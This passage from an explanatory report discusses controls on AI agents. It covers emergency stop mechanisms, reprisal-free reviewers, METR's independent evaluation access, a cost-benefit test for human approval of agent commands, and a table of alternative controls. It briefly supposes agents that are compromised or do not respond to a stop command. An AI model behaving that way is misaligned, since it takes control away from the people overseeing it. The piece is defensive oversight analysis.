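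The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and Microsoft was not using it in training when the draft came out. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and planned to release a revised version toward the end of the year. Hennis advises companies to treat the code as evidence of how the models should behave, not as a safeguard. Some of it is specific enough to test. For example, a company could run a drill in which it gives an agent a stopping condition and checks whether the agent stops.

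Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that this emergency brake is one of his seven rules and quotes the advice to "trust the model the least". Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* also lists tamper-proof activity logs, independent audits and the disclosure of security failures among his proposals. Nadella also said that companies deploying AI should not simply rely on the model maker's assurances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

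The value of the brake depends on who is authorized to use it. If only a senior engineer may use it, the reviewer who first notices a problem has to persuade someone else to sign off, the same step that can discourage overrides elsewhere. To meet the second requirement, the company would have to authorize the reviewer herself. Logs could help her by showing an auditor how little time reviewers had, or harm her by showing a manager who stops the agent most often.

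These measures are useful because even a reviewer with perfect incentives could not control an agent that didn't respond to her commands. But they mainly concern control over the model, and an employer could still penalize the reviewer for using that control. The EDPS's call for a way to halt a system without reprisal addresses the reviewer's problem more directly.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, addresses the independence of evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

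METR's staff don't depend on an Anthropic manager for a rating, and their criticism can reach the public. This protects them better than an internal complaints office would. However, they evaluate models and do not approve an agent's everyday actions. At the pace in the staffing example, six people could review only 360 actions a day. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which might make its staff write more cautiously, although the lack of a veto reduces that danger. An ordinary company probably won't let its reviewers publish their findings, but it could let the head of the review team report to the board or a major customer without management's approval.

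### When human approval is the wrong tool

Even a well-treated reviewer is worth her cost only if she prevents enough harm. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that she catches the mistake, H the harm it would do and T the cost of a review. Leaving aside mistaken rejections, a review pays for itself if

p × d × H > T

At $400 for 60 reviews, T is about $6.67.

| Chance that the action is wrong | Catch rate | Harm at which a review pays for itself |
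|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | $83 |
| 0.1% | 80% | $8,300 |
| 0.1% | 13.6% | $49,000 |

In the bottom row, approval makes sense only for actions that could do very serious damage. For most routine commands, a company would do better with another kind of control.

| Situation | Better tool |
|---|---|
| The agent should never take the action, such as deleting the only backup | Remove its permission to do so |
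| A mistake is cheap and easy to undo | Let the agent act, then check a sample |
| Harm occurs within seconds, as in automated trading | Set fixed limits in advance |
| The prompt can't show what a command will do | Run the command on a copy and review the result |
| Nearly all actions are harmless, but there are thousands of them | Use an automated check and send people the doubtful cases |

A company should also test its automated check, using the same seeded test cases it gives its reviewers. Anthropic's check did far better than the human testers but still missed about one in nine of the dangerous commands. A check that blocks many safe commands could also lead people to switch it off. The company should reserve human review for decisions where people can add something. A person who knows what a customer asked for can often tell that a plan is misguided before the agent starts, but may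 have much less to add when the agent asks to run its fortieth command.

Human approval is also the wrong tool if the company mainly wants someone's name on the decision. If it can't give reviewers enough time and information to find mistakes, it should remove the approval prompt and restrict the agent instead. Otherwise, engineers may leave out other safeguards because they believe someone is checking. Some laws require a human to make certain decisions about people, and where they do, the organization should give its reviewers the time and freedom to disagree.
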